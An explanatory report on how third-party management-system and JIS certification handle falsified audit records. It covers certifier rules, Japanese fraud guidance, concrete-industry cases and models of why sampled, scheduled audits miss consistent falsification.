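# How third-party certification holds up when audited management records are falsified

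## How management-system certification works

In third-party certification, an outside body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, so that customers and regulators do not have to check the company themselves. Aso Concrete Industry, a maker of ready-mixed concrete in Kasuya in Japan's Fukuoka Prefecture, lost its certification under the Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS) in November 2026. According to Fukuoka Now's *Aso Concrete loses JIS certification over falsified records* (2026), inspectors established that the company had long mixed in cement contrary to its declared plans and had falsified management records to hide it. The company estimated that it had delivered about 16,800 cubic metres of noncompliant concrete to some 190 sites since 2021.

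Customers of a certified firm rarely see its records. They see the certificate, and trust that somebody qualified has looked.

### Who checks whom, and who pays

A management system is the set of policies, procedures, responsibilities and records by which an organisation controls quality, information security, safety or some other aim. A bakery that writes down its oven temperatures, names the person who checks them and keeps the log has the beginnings of one. Standards bodies publish lists of what a full system must contain. The most widely used is ISO 9001, the quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). CEN's *Quality management systems* (2026), the final draft of the new edition, sets requirements for when an organisation "needs to demonstrate its ability to consistently provide products and services" that satisfy its customers and the law. A company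 could declare that it meets them, but buyers tend to want independent confirmation, which certifiers sell.

The certifier audits a company's management system and grants, suspends or withdraws the certificate. An accreditor checks the certifier. ISMS-AC (2026), a Japanese accreditor that works mainly on information security, lists the standards that apply in its field. The company must meet ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, its certifier must meet ISO/IEC 27006-1, and the accreditor must meet ISO/IEC 17011. Only its peers abroad check the accreditor. Accreditors examine one another and then recognise each other's work, so that a certificate issued in one country is accepted in another.

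ISMS-AC accredits 27 certifiers, and 8,470 organisations held information-security certificates under its accreditation at the latest year-end count. It checks those organisations only indirectly, by sampling the certifiers' work. Some certifiers have more than one accreditor. BSI, a large British certifier, announced in March 2026 that it held accreditation for the same standard from ANAB in the United States, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands (BSI, 2026).

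The company pays the certifier that audits it, and the certifier pays the accreditor that oversees it. The customers who rely on the certificate pay neither. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), the rulebook for certifiers of management systems, also known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, describes the client's payment as "a potential threat to impartiality". The certifier must document how it eliminates or minimises each such threat, and what risk remains. ISO also lists threats other than money. A certifier that helped a client build its management system would later be auditing its own work. An auditor who has visited the same plant for years may trust people instead of seeking evidence, and one who fears that the client will replace him may be too lenient.

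All of these safeguards concern the certifier's conduct. They may keep an auditor from ignoring problems, but they do little about a client that lies to a diligent auditor.

### The three-year cycle

A company applies to a certifier and signs a contract, and the certifier then carries out an initial audit in two stages. In the first stage, the auditor reads the company's documents, such as its policies, procedures and internal audits, and judges whether the management system is complete enough to be worth a full visit. In the second, an audit team goes on site to see whether people work the way the documents describe. The team reports what it found, and someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

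The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system. Before the certificate expires, it carries out a recertification audit of the whole system, and the cycle begins again. It may also carry out special audits outside this schedule, for instance after a complaint.

Sato Watanabe, a Tokyo paving company, is a typical example. JSA Solutions' *QMS Registration Information Sheet* (2026) records that the company first gained its ISO 9001 certificate in June 1998, last renewed it on 9 June 2025 and holds it until 8 June 2028. A newer example is AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, which announced certification of the management system behind several of its AI services in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025, with no findings.

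An audit "finding" usually means a nonconformity, which ISO defines as the "non-fulfilment of a requirement". A nonconformity is major if it affects the capability of the management system to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities on the same requirement can add up to a major one, because together they may point to a failure of the system. The company then has to correct the problem, find its cause and satisfy the certifier that the remedy works. If it fails to, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Most audits that find a nonconformity end with a correction and a file note, without suspension or withdrawal.

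### What an auditor does in a day

The audit day opens with a meeting at which the auditor confirms the plan with the managers. A guide appointed by the company then takes the auditor round the site. A stranger in a concrete plant needs a guide, but it means that someone who works there accompanies the auditor.

Auditors spend most of their time on records. For example, an auditor might pick a few orders and trace each one back from the delivery slip to the batch record, then to the test result, and then to the calibration certificate of the machine that produced the result. This quickly reveals gaps, missing signatures, expired calibrations and tests that nobody ran. The auditor interviews staff, often operators as well as managers, about how they do a job and what they do when it goes wrong. If an operator has never heard of a posted procedure, the auditor records a finding. The auditor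 also watches some of the work, but only what is under way that day.

ISO states that any audit rests on sampling and is therefore "not a guarantee of 100 % conformity with requirements". The auditor must gather enough objective evidence for a certification decision, while the company is responsible for consistently meeting the standard.

Records, interviews and observation are not equally easy to fake. A record is the company's own account of what happened, and the auditor usually reads it weeks or months later. Watching the work removes that delay. On a tunnel for Japan's Hokkaido Shinkansen line, for example, workers interfered with the equipment that measures the water content of concrete so that the readings appeared to meet the required standard. The Nation's *JRTT investigates concrete testing at Hokkaido rail tunnel* reports that the railway construction authority discovered this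 after one of its officials witnessed a test on 12 June 2026. A later investigation found similar manipulation in early December and early February. The official worked for the client, not a certifier, but an auditor who read only the December and February results would have seen numbers that met the standard.

The day ends with a closing meeting, at which the auditor presents the findings and the company has a chance to dispute them.

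### What the different documents vouch for

According to ISO, a certifier that issues a management-system certificate vouches that the system conforms to the standard, that it can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and that the organisation has put it into effect. The certifier does not guarantee any particular product. A factory with an excellent quality system can still ship a bad batch, and this does not automatically invalidate its certificate. The certificate also has a stated scope. Sato Watanabe's covers the design and construction of paving and civil-engineering structures and the design and manufacture of asphalt concrete, so it gives no assurance to a customer who buys something else from the firm.

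In product certification, the certifier vouches that a named product meets a product standard, usually after testing samples and often after auditing the factory's quality control as well. Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, which ISO (2026) lists separately from the standard for certifiers of management systems. Japan's JIS mark, which Aso Concrete lost, is a product certification. For example, an entry in the General Building Research Corporation of Japan's *List of Registered Product Certifications* names one company, Asahi Namakon, one factory in Miyazaki Prefecture and two kinds of ready-mixed concrete, and it requires the mark on the delivery slip of every truckload. The certifier does not test every truckload, however. Between tests, the mark depends on the factory's own controls, and the evidence that those controls work is mostly in the factory's own records. Cases of falsification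 under the JIS mark are therefore relevant to management-system certification too.

In an attestation report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. The report is not a certificate, though sales departments tend to blur the two. The usual example is the SOC 2 report, which cloud and software firms show to business customers. In the report's fuller form, the accountant describes the controls, the tests made of them over a past period and any exceptions, and leaves the reader to judge whether the exceptions matter. The opinion covers only those controls during that period. The accountant is bound by the rules of the accounting profession and works outside the chain of certifiers and accreditors.

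### False records and their near neighbours

People use "fake certification" for several quite different things, and the remedy for one is often useless against another.

Most nonconformities involve no deceit. In September 2024, for example, the General Building Research Corporation suspended Asahi Namakon's use of the mark for paving concrete because part of the concrete's quality fell short of the standard in the certifier's routine product test. The certifier's entry records only the failed test. In this case the arrangement worked as intended.

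A falsified record is one that somebody has knowingly made or altered to show something that did not happen or a result that nobody obtained, so an honest mistake does not count. The same certifier encountered falsification at another concrete maker, Seibu Namakon, in the same month. The Kanto Bureau of Economy, Trade and Industry reported in *Withdrawal of Seibu Namakon's JIS Certification* (2024) that the company had long shipped some products with a different mix from the one stated in buyers' documents, and had altered some quality-control records to hide nonconformities. Shipping the wrong mix was a nonconformity, while altering the records was falsification, which did separate damage because it removed the evidence an auditor would have used to notice the wrong mix. A record can also be falsified when the product is sound, as when a technician skips an inspection but signs for it.

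A forged certificate deceives the customer without involving the certifier. For example, an employee of a supplier whose certificate has lapsed might change the expiry date on the PDF before sending it to a customer. This is the easiest of these frauds to expose. ISO expects certifiers to give the public access to the status of the certificates they issue, so the customer only has to ask the certifier. This check would not have helped a customer of Seibu Namakon, because the company's certificate was genuine.

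The certifier's own report may also be false. An auditor may sign for a site visit that never took place, or copy last year's findings under this year's date. The company may know about the deception, or may believe that it has passed a real audit. A false report differs from a careless one, where the auditor visits the site and opens the files but misses a contradiction that a competent colleague would have caught.

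A valid certificate can rest on worthless records for three reasons: the company deceived a diligent certifier, the certifier was careless, or the certifier helped to produce the false evidence. Customers cannot tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies. Better auditor training might cure carelessness but would not stop an auditor who is paid to invent evidence. Stricter supervision of certifiers might catch that auditor but miss a client who is skilled at deception.

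### How many certificates there are

The ISO Survey is the main count of management-system certificates. Its latest edition, Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), lists more than 3.28 million certificates valid on 31 December 2025 and more than 5.25 million sites across the standards it covers. ISO 9001 accounts for almost half of the certificates.

| Standard | Subject | Valid certificates | Sites |
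|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,611,729 | 2,419,972 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 739,390 | 1,246,566 |
| ISO 45001 | Occupational health and safety | 599,532 | 1,011,191 |

The 2025 edition is also the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems under which AWS holds its certificate.

The survey covers only certifiers whose accreditors belong to the mutual-recognition arrangement of Global ACI, the international association of accreditors. The 2020 survey had much the same restriction (IAF, *2020 ISO Survey Results Published*, 2021), so certificates from unaccredited certifiers have long been missing from the figures. Comparisons between years also need care. In an infographic by GlobalSTD (2025) on the previous edition, several counts more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, one of them from 300,410 to 676,232. Fuller reporting by certifiers probably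 explains most of the increase, because companies do not build management systems that quickly.

China's market regulator counted 4.47 million valid certificates from 1,214 certifiers in 2025, according to *The statistical data on China's certification, accreditation, inspection, and testing* (2026). That exceeds the survey's worldwide total, presumably because the Chinese count includes product certificates and others outside the survey's list. The certifiers' revenue was 59.1 billion yuan, or roughly 13,000 yuan for each valid certificate. This average is crude, since some certificates surely bring in far more than others, but 13,000 yuan a year cannot pay for many days of an auditor's time.

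## What the rules tell a certifier to do about false evidence

The clauses on suspending and withdrawing certification in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the rulebook for certifiers, do not mention fraud. A certifier that learns of falsified records has to treat them as a failure to meet the standard the client is certified to. For anything more specific, it must look to national guidance or its own contract.

The 2015 edition is still in force. In September 2020, ISO confirmed it for a further five years. UKAS, the British accreditor, welcomed the decision because a wholesale revision would have meant new procedures and retrained auditors. In October 2026, UKAS still named the edition in a *Latest news* item in connection with a new accreditation programme.

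### The general rules

A Philippine accreditor has turned the standard into questions for the certifiers it assesses, in *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021). These are the clauses that matter most when evidence proves false:

| Clause | Subject | What the certifier does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6.4.2 | Special audits | Visits at short notice or unannounced because of a complaint, a change or a suspension | None |
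| 9.8 | Complaints | Investigates, decides and reports the outcome to the complainant | None |
| 9.6.5.2 | Suspension | Suspends a client that persistently or seriously fails the requirements, refuses audits or asks for suspension | None |
| 9.6.5.4 | Restoration | Restores the certificate once the client has resolved the problem | In most cases within six months |
| 9.6.5.4 | Withdrawal | Withdraws the certificate, or reduces its scope, if the client does not resolve the problem | Set by the certifier |
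| 9.6.5.5 | Scope reduction | Removes the parts of the business that persistently or seriously fail | None |

Years of altered test data would count as persistent failure and probably as serious failure. ISO requires only one of the two for suspension. DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, writes "persistently and seriously" in its own procedure. Read literally, that wording would not cover a single grave fraud, but DNV can also suspend a client for breaking the certification agreement.

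Some certifiers also replace the rule's "shall" with "may". BSI writes that a client "may be suspended" on these grounds, and DNV that it "may initiate" suspension. In ISO's vocabulary, "shall" indicates a requirement and "may" a permission. The difference probably matters less than it seems, because the certifier already decides what counts as a serious failure.

People who took no part in the audit decide whether to suspend a certificate, just as they decide whether to grant one. The team leader must report anything that could lead to suspension so that those people can review it (9.6.1). The client can appeal, and the people who hear the appeal must have taken no part in the audit or the decision (9.7.2).

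During a suspension the certificate is temporarily invalid. To regain it, the company has to show that it has corrected the problem. The certifier may check this by reading documents that the company supplies, going on site only "where necessary" (9.4.10). This rule is poorly suited to a company that was suspended over false documents. A site visit would be sensible in that case, but ISO leaves the choice to the certifier.

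The complaints procedure matters most to employees who report falsification. The certifier must gather and verify the information itself (9.8.7) and keep the matter confidential (9.8.5). It must also refer a valid complaint to the company "at an appropriate time" (9.8.4). Referring it on the day it arrives would give the company time to alter its files, but the wording allows the certifier to make an unannounced visit first.

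Customers are in a weaker position. ISO lists public access to certificate status among its principles, which are not auditable requirements in their own right, and puts the binding rules on public information in clause 8.1. Customers also learn much less from a certificate's status than from the reason for it. When a complaint leads to an investigation, the certifier decides with the complainant and the company whether to publish the outcome (9.8.11), so a company that has falsified its records has a say in whether its customers hear about the complaint.

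### Japan's guidance on fraud

Japanese authorities have spelled out much of what ISO leaves open. On 29 July 2008 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a guideline on the credibility of management-system certification. It advised certifiers to make clear how they would treat organisations that had gained certificates through "deliberate false explanations". The accreditor ISMS-AC states its position in *Basic Approach to Management System Certification*, which dates from 2010 and was last revised in March 2024.

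The 2024 revision replaced "deliberate false explanation" with a broader term, "fraudulent act". ISMS-AC attributes the change to the mandatory document MD 7 and the informative document ID 15, which IAF, then the international association of accreditors, issued in 2023. ISMS-AC now defines a fraudulent act as intentional misrepresentation to interested parties, concealment of information or supply of false information that leads to an intentional breach of the certification rules. It puts this definition in quotation marks, so the wording is presumably IAF's. A company can now commit a fraudulent act without telling an auditor anything untrue, for example by hiding a file.

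ISMS-AC gives four examples of what can start an inquiry. The company may disclose the matter itself, a government agency may find that the company broke the law, a third party may supply credible information, or the certifier may conclude from objective evidence that fraud could have occurred. Only the last could easily come out of the certifier's own audit.

ISMS-AC admits that judging intent is difficult and sets no uniform test. If the organisation as a whole took part, the certifier may infer that the act was intentional. Otherwise it has to judge each case carefully. Accidental errors and wrong statements that came from a misunderstanding do not count as intentional falsification.

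An annex covers where a certifier might find evidence, and most of it concerns what the company told or showed the auditor.

- In the application form, the auditor checks important facts on site and has mistakes corrected. If a false entry stays uncorrected, the certifier treats it as fraud, and it does the same when a company fails to report a later change.
- Documents shown at an audit can prove fraud if the certifier kept them. If it gave them back, it can still prove its case provided it can identify which documents they were.
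- An auditor's report can serve as proof. So can notes and checklists, if they identify the item or the document number and the certifier can confirm the facts.
- Concealment includes moving records to another place or stopping a production process while the auditors are there. The certifier needs objective evidence that this happened.

The annex excludes anything outside the audit plan because the company had not prepared for questions about it. If something was in the plan but the auditor did not check it, the certifier can still prove fraud from the application or other documents the company submitted. The document numbers an auditor writes down during the visit could decide the case years later.

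If the fraud seriously affected the certification decision, the certifier suspends or withdraws the certificate under ISO's clause 9.6.5. ISMS-AC does not say when suspension is enough, and it offers no lighter sanction to a company that confesses. After a withdrawal for fraud, the certifier informs ISMS-AC and publishes the company's details for one year or until the company has a new certificate, whichever comes first.

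**When the company may reapply.** After a certificate is withdrawn, no certifier should accept a new application from the company until it has removed the cause of the withdrawal and done enough to prevent a recurrence. ISMS-AC expects this to take about a year. It keeps a central record of such companies for certifiers to use, because a company could otherwise move to a certifier that had not heard of the case. The certifier that receives the new application decides whether the company has waited long enough, and ISMS-AC reviews that decision at the certifier's next accreditation assessment.

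That last arrangement is weak because the new certifier gains a paying client by deciding that the wait is over. ISMS-AC's later review may discourage a hasty decision, but by the time it happens, the company already has its certificate and its name has come off the public list.

### Two certifiers' procedures

The Japan Testing Center for Construction Materials (JTCCM) certifies management systems in the construction industry. The current version of its rules, in force since April 2026, follows the Japanese approach closely and adds detail about the visit. JTCCM can arrive unannounced if it expects the company to hide information, for instance after a tip from an insider, or if it thinks a false explanation is very likely and suspects that someone may destroy the evidence. It telephones the company on the morning of the visit. The rules mention that the company may refuse to let the team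 in.

Clients must promptly report scandals that could affect the credibility of certification. If JTCCM concludes that a deliberate false explanation seriously affected a certification decision, it suspends the certificate for up to six months. If the deception has also greatly damaged trust in the certification system, JTCCM withdraws the certificate and publishes the company's name and address, the date and the reason. In an ordinary withdrawal, it only removes the company from the register.

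JTCCM's second condition for withdrawal is odd because damage to trust depends partly on how many people hear about the fraud. If two companies told the same lie, the one reported in the newspapers would be more likely to lose its certificate.

The rules of TUV USA, the American arm of the TÜV Nord group, are more general. Its *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2024) does not name fraud as a ground for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. An auditor can recommend suspension because of the number or nature of major nonconformities, and office staff can start the process after substantiated complaints from a client's customers. A technical reviewer who took no part in the audit then decides. A suspended company has six months to send objective evidence that it has done what the certifier asked, or it loses the certificate. Depending on the reason, TUV USA may also withdraw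 a certificate without suspending it first, and it would probably do so in a case of proven fraud.

TUV USA is more specific about what happens afterwards. In the letter of suspension, it tells the company to remove every reference to the certificate from its website. A named employee checks that the company has done so, and a manager takes over if it has not complied within 30 days.

| | JTCCM | TUV USA |
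|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deception as a named ground | Yes | No |
| Longest suspension | Six months | Six months |
| Withdrawal without prior suspension | Yes, if the deception also damaged trust in certification | Possible, depending on the reason |
| Publication of the reason | For up to a year after withdrawal for deception | Not in the procedure |
| Wait before reapplying | Normally one year after withdrawal for deception | Not in the procedure |

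The same falsified record could have different consequences depending on who issued the certificate. JTCCM has clearer rules, though they require it to prove intent. TUV USA can act on the failed requirement alone, which is quicker, but a customer may never learn that the record was falsified.

### Certifiers that deceive their accreditor

The rules are stricter when the certifier itself supplies false information. ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information, or Intentional Violation* quotes clause 7.11.2 of ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. If there is evidence that a certifier has behaved fraudulently, or if it intentionally provides false information or conceals information, the accreditor "shall initiate its process for withdrawal of accreditation". ISO has no equally direct instruction for a certifier whose client deceives it.

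ANAB, the American accreditor, acts on "credible evidence". If the certifier is still applying for accreditation, ANAB ends the application and allows no appeal. If it is already accredited, ANAB sends it a notice and suspends it for at least 30 days. The certifier has 10 business days from the notice to submit information that refutes the evidence. If it does not refute the evidence, ANAB withdraws the accreditation when the suspension ends. The certifier can contest the facts only during those 10 days, because it can appeal only on the ground that ANAB did not follow its own process.

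Accreditors allow more time in ordinary cases. According to UKAS's *Sanctions*, a suspended body usually regains its accreditation within three months, but a suspension can last nine months in exceptional circumstances.

ANAB also publishes its decisions. Its list of withdrawals for certifiers of management systems has 78 entries from January 2020 to July 2026. It describes 72 as voluntary, including ten that followed an acquisition. Three entries concern a programme that had ended, one concerns a scheme requirement, and one concerns ANAB's decision to stop work in Russia and Belarus. The remaining entry, for a certifier called Graybie, gives the reason as "Financial/Nonconforming". ANAB's separate list of suspensions has eight entries, of which six are voluntary, one is financial and one is connected with the war in Ukraine.

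None of the 86 entries mentions fraud. Perhaps certifiers almost never deceive ANAB, or perhaps ANAB rarely finds out. A certifier under suspicion might also give up its accreditation before ANAB acts, and the lists would then presumably show a voluntary withdrawal. The lists don't show which explanation is right. They also cover only certifiers, so they contain nothing about companies that deceived their certifier.

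### A confession after a clean audit

Suppose a maker of steel parts holds an ISO 9001 certificate. In May its certifier carries out a surveillance audit and finds nothing wrong. In June the company admits that its laboratory has been altering strength-test results for five years.

The certifier must have a documented procedure for suspending and withdrawing certificates, and it must now follow it. People other than the May auditors must review the case. Five years of altered results amount to persistent failure by any ordinary reading, so the certifier would find it hard to justify leaving the certificate in place. ISO requires it to suspend the certificate, or to reduce its scope if the failure is confined to one part of the business. The certifier must restore the certificate if the company resolves the problem in the time allowed, and otherwise must withdraw it or reduce its scope.

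The certifier decides much of the rest. It can send a team unannounced or arrange a date. It sets the deadline, and it can accept written proof of the remedy or insist on watching the laboratory at work. Its own procedure and its contract with the company determine whether it can withdraw the certificate at once. A certifier that follows the Japanese guidance must publish the case after a withdrawal for fraud, but ISO's general rules only concern the certificate's status.

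Under the Japanese guidance, the certifier would also have to decide whether this was fraud in relation to the certification. The confession makes intent easier to establish, though it matters whether managers knew or one technician acted alone. The certifier would also look for proof that altered results had reached its auditors. If the May auditor recorded the numbers of the test reports he read, the case is simple. If the laboratory had never been in the audit plan, the annex would seem to exclude the case, and the company might avoid a finding of fraud despite having altered the same data. The certifier could still suspend the certification because the company failed to meet ISO 9001.

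The choice of sanction greatly affects how long a company goes without a valid certificate. If the certifier suspends the certificate in June, it could be valid again before the end of the year. After a withdrawal for fraud, the company would normally have to wait about a year before applying for a new one.

The laboratory altered results for five years, longer than the three-year certification cycle, so the certifier has issued or renewed a certificate at least once during that time. The clauses on special audits, suspension and withdrawal do not require it to reopen those decisions. Suspension makes the certificate temporarily invalid but does not cancel it for the earlier years. ISO comes closest to requiring a retrospective review at the next recertification audit, which could be two years away, when the certifier must review its previous surveillance reports and consider how the system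 performed over the latest cycle (9.6.3.1.2).

Under the Japanese guidance, the certifier goes back to its old files, but only to establish what the company did. Neither ISMS-AC nor the ISO clauses on suspension require anyone to ask whether the May auditor should have noticed the false evidence. The certifier has to correct poor work through its own management system, but only if it first reaches the unwelcome conclusion that its work was poor. The confession alone cannot show whether the company deceived a careful auditor or the auditor missed something obvious. A review of the May audit might, and the certifier has the records for one, because ISO requires it to keep its audit reports (9.9.2).

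### Whether finding fraud is the auditor's job

A certifier in this position would probably say that an audit is not a fraud investigation. The rules give that position good support, and under them the clean report in May was not wrong. The third article of JTCCM's rules repeats ISO's principle that the company is responsible for conformity. At the closing meeting the auditor tells the client that sampling introduces uncertainty, and the written report includes a disclaimer to the same effect (9.4.7.2 and 9.4.8.2).

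Certifiers also lack an investigator's powers. JTCCM normally announces an audit three months ahead, sends the plan a month ahead and asks the client to agree to it. Clients can refuse its auditors entry even on an unannounced visit, and the auditors cannot search a laboratory or compel a technician to answer. ISMS-AC's caution about intent is consistent with these limits, since an auditor trained in quality systems has no special skill in telling deliberate falsification from careless record-keeping. Staff may also stop talking openly about ordinary mistakes if an auditor treats everyone as a suspect.

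Critics can reply that this defence is inadequate. The disclaimer is given at the closing meeting to the client, who knows whether the records are false, while the customers who rely on the certificate are absent. ISO also requires auditors to verify information before it counts as audit evidence (9.4.4.1), so collecting what the company hands over is not enough. JTCCM's rule for visits where it expects concealment shows that certifiers already accept that clients may deceive them. European law on medical devices goes further and makes unannounced visits compulsory.

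The critics have the stronger argument on this point. A certifier cannot promise to detect every forgery, and ISO does not require it to, but that does not entitle the auditor to take records on trust. An audit can still give false records a reasonable chance of being discovered. For example, an auditor does not need police powers to ask for a test to be repeated while he watches.

The harder disagreement is over what "verified" means. An auditor might verify a strength-test result by comparing it with the laboratory's logbook, but the two will match if the same technician altered both. A stricter auditor would compare the result with something the company could not easily rewrite, such as an outside laboratory's copy of its own report, or would have the sample tested again. ISO's clauses on gathering evidence do not specify which check is enough. The stricter check takes longer, and the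 company that pays for the audit has little reason to ask for it.

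## Why sampled, scheduled audits miss consistent false records

An auditor who reads twenty test reports can miss falsification in two ways. The false reports may all fall outside his sample, or he may read one and take it for genuine. Certifiers' disclaimers about sampling concern the first problem. The second is more serious because a larger sample does much less to solve it.

### The chance of finding one

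Suppose that a steel maker's laboratory has altered 5% of its strength-test reports. Call this share f. An auditor draws n reports at random, and when he comes to a false one he has a chance q of recognising it. For any single report, the chance that it is false and that he notices is q times f. The chance that he passes over it is 1 − qf, and the chance that he does so n times in a row is (1 − qf)ⁿ. The chance P that he finds at least one false report is the remainder:

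P = 1 − (1 − qf)ⁿ

If an auditor samples 20 reports and recognises every false one (q = 1), P is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If he recognises one in ten false reports (q = 0.1), P drops to about 10%. If the false reports look exactly like real ones (q = 0), P is zero.

| Chance of recognising a false report (q) | 20 reports read | 40 reports read | 200 reports read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 87% | Over 99% |
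| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An auditor with q = 0.1 has to read about 205 test reports to have the same chance as a sharper colleague who reads 20. No auditor reads that many on an ordinary audit day, because they also have to interview staff and watch work being done.

Even these figures overstate the chance of detection. The formula treats each false report as an independent chance to detect falsification, but false reports from one laboratory tend to be false in the same way. If a technician raises every weak result to just above the limit and changes the logbook to match, an auditor will recognize either all of the false reports he reads or none of them, depending on whether he knows the trick. In that case q is the chance that he knows it, and the formula becomes P = q × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]. With q = 0.1 and 20 reports, P is 6.4%, and it cannot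 exceed 10% even if he reads the whole archive.

The two versions differ most for a company that falsifies every report (f = 100%). If the auditor has an independent chance of spotting the falsification in each report, he catches the company 88% of the time. If he can spot it either in every report or in none, he catches the company 10% of the time. A company that alters every report consistently can therefore be less likely to be caught than one that alters a few clumsily.

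### Three audits in three years

A certified company normally has three audits in each cycle. If the audits were independent, an auditor with q = 0.1 who read 20 reports each year would have a 26% chance of finding a false one over the cycle. With q = 1, the chance would be 95%.

Successive audits of the same company are rarely independent. The certifier often sends the same auditor, or another with the same checklist, and by the second visit the company knows which files auditors ask for. If the falsification is still hidden in the third year by the same means as in the first, three audits together have only a 9.5% chance of finding it, compared with 6.4% for one. Surveillance audits are also partial, so in some years nobody may open the laboratory's files at all.

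Advance notice makes false records harder to detect. The company can use the weeks before a visit to repair the records the auditor is most likely to request, which lowers f in the sample but not in the archive. It can also run the laboratory properly on the day of the visit. Someone who starts falsifying records just after a surveillance audit usually has most of a year before the next one.

### What a clean audit tells a customer

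Suppose that 100 of 1,000 certified companies falsify 5% of their records, and that an honest company never looks like a falsifier. Nobody knows the true share of companies that falsify records.

If the auditors read 20 records at each company and recognise every false one, they catch about 64 of the 100 falsifying companies. The other 36 pass, as do the 900 honest companies, so a customer who sees a clean audit should put the chance of falsification at 36 in 936, or about 3.8%. If the auditors recognise only one false record in ten, about 90 falsifiers pass and the chance is 90 in 990, or 9.1%. The customer's estimate before the audit was 10%, so the customer has learned almost nothing about falsification. Three clean audits in a row also leave the estimate at about 9.1% if each audit misses the same false records.

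The auditor may have learned a good deal about honest mistakes. An expired calibration certificate is easy to see, so q is close to 1, and a sample of 20 gives the auditor a fair chance of finding it. Finding such mistakes could easily make a certifier too confident that the same sample would detect false records.

### What makes a false record easier to recognise

The most direct way to raise q is to compare the report with data the client does not control. Besides an outside laboratory's copies, the auditor can use customers' tests of the steel on arrival or the power company's figures for the electricity the furnace used. The auditor has to get these directly from the source, because the client could have altered any copy it holds.

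Physical retesting can bring q close to 1 for the items tested. It is expensive, so n will be small, but the higher q makes up for this. With f at 5%, retesting two items gives a 9.75% chance of exposing a false result, slightly more than reading 20 reports at q = 0.1. Physical checks have exposed fraud at certified Japanese manufacturers. However, the item must still exist, and a test arranged in advance may only show how the company works when it expects a visitor.

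Reconciling stock with output works best against a company that cheats on every load, a pattern that sampling detects poorly. Suppose a concrete plant declares 300 kilograms of cement per cubic metre and delivers 10,000 cubic metres in a year. It should have used 3,000 tonnes of cement. If the cement supplier's invoices add up to 2,700 tonnes, the plant has to account for the other 300, even if its batch records are consistent. If only 5% of the loads are short, each by a tenth, the gap is 15 tonnes, which an error in measuring the silo could explain.

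Staff often know what the records hide, so interviewing them away from the company's guide probably helps too, though nervous employees may reasonably doubt that what they say will stay private. According to Newswise, Terry Taylor, who studies the economics of operations at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that factory owners coach their employees, who are often afraid of losing their jobs, and that software exists to produce two sets of reports. He suggested hotlines for workers.

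### When falsifying pays

So far the company's behaviour has been fixed. In practice it decides whether to falsify, and the standard way to analyse that decision goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on the economics of law enforcement. Falsifying pays if

G > D × L

where G is the gain, D the probability of detection and L the loss if someone finds out. Suppose the steel maker saves 10 million yen by inventing results instead of running the tests. If it faces a 64% chance of detection, a loss of about 16 million yen is enough to make honesty the better choice. At a little under 10%, the loss has to exceed 100 million. If detection is impossible, no penalty is large enough.

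D differs from the formula's P because employees, customers and regulators may also discover the fraud. D is also the company's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. The condition assumes that whoever decides to falsify also bears the loss, but a laboratory manager who invents results to meet a deadline may care about this quarter's deliveries and have left before anybody finds out.

In theory, the condition offers two ways to deter fraud, more auditing or harsher punishment. Both assume that the company accepts the audit, but a company can also spend money to keep an audit from detecting violations. *Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) describes how the Quaker Pet Group, a large supplier to Walmart, evaded Walmart's workplace inspections. One of its own suppliers would not have passed, so it falsified its order forms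 to claim that the goods came from a factory Walmart had certified.

### How more auditing can lead to more hiding

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. A buyer audits a supplier whose site may be dangerous. The supplier can spend money on care, which makes the site safe with probability r, and on hiding any danger from the auditor, which succeeds with probability h. The buyer chooses a, the chance that an audit finds a danger that isn't hidden. The supplier is exposed only if the site is unsafe, the hiding fails and the audit finds the danger, so the chance of exposure is a(1 − r)(1 − h). An exposed supplier loses the order.

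More auditing gives a supplier more reason both to take care and to hide dangers, but each makes the other less useful. A supplier that can hide a danger gains little from removing it. If concealment is easy to increase, more auditing leads the supplier to hide much more and take less care.

More auditing reduces care when C′(h) > (1 − h) × C″(h), which Plambeck and Taylor call the "backfiring condition". Here h is the probability that hiding succeeds, C(h) is the cost of hiding, C′ is its marginal cost and C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost rises. If the cost grows with the square of h, the condition holds when hiding succeeds more than half the time.

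An invented example shows the size of the effect. Let the order be worth 1 to the supplier, let care cost r² and hiding h²/2, and let the supplier bear no cost of its own from an accident. The supplier's best choices are then:

| Auditing (a) | Site is safe (r) | Hiding works (h) | Audit exposes the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11% | 27% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% | 51% | 25% |
| 90% | 8% | 83% | 14% |

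Moving from 30% to 60% helps somewhat, but at 90% the site is less safe than at 30%, and the auditor catches the supplier less often. In the detection formula, the buyer has raised n and the supplier has responded by lowering q.

*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* finds that publishing bad audit reports, or penalising a supplier for harm or for trying to deceive the auditor, can also backfire. Under the backfiring condition, paying the supplier less can increase care, because a less valuable order gives the supplier less reason to lie. In the example, cutting the order's value by a third at 90% auditing brings the chance of a safe site back up to 15%. By the same logic, a certificate that gives access to large contracts gives its holder more reason to deceive the auditor.

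Making hiding more expensive looks more promising. In the example, doubling its cost while auditing stays at 90% raises the chance of a safe site from 8% to 31%. This supports using the hotlines and outside data that raise q. However, an earlier version of the paper warns that making deception harder can also be counterproductive, so the result does not hold for every method.

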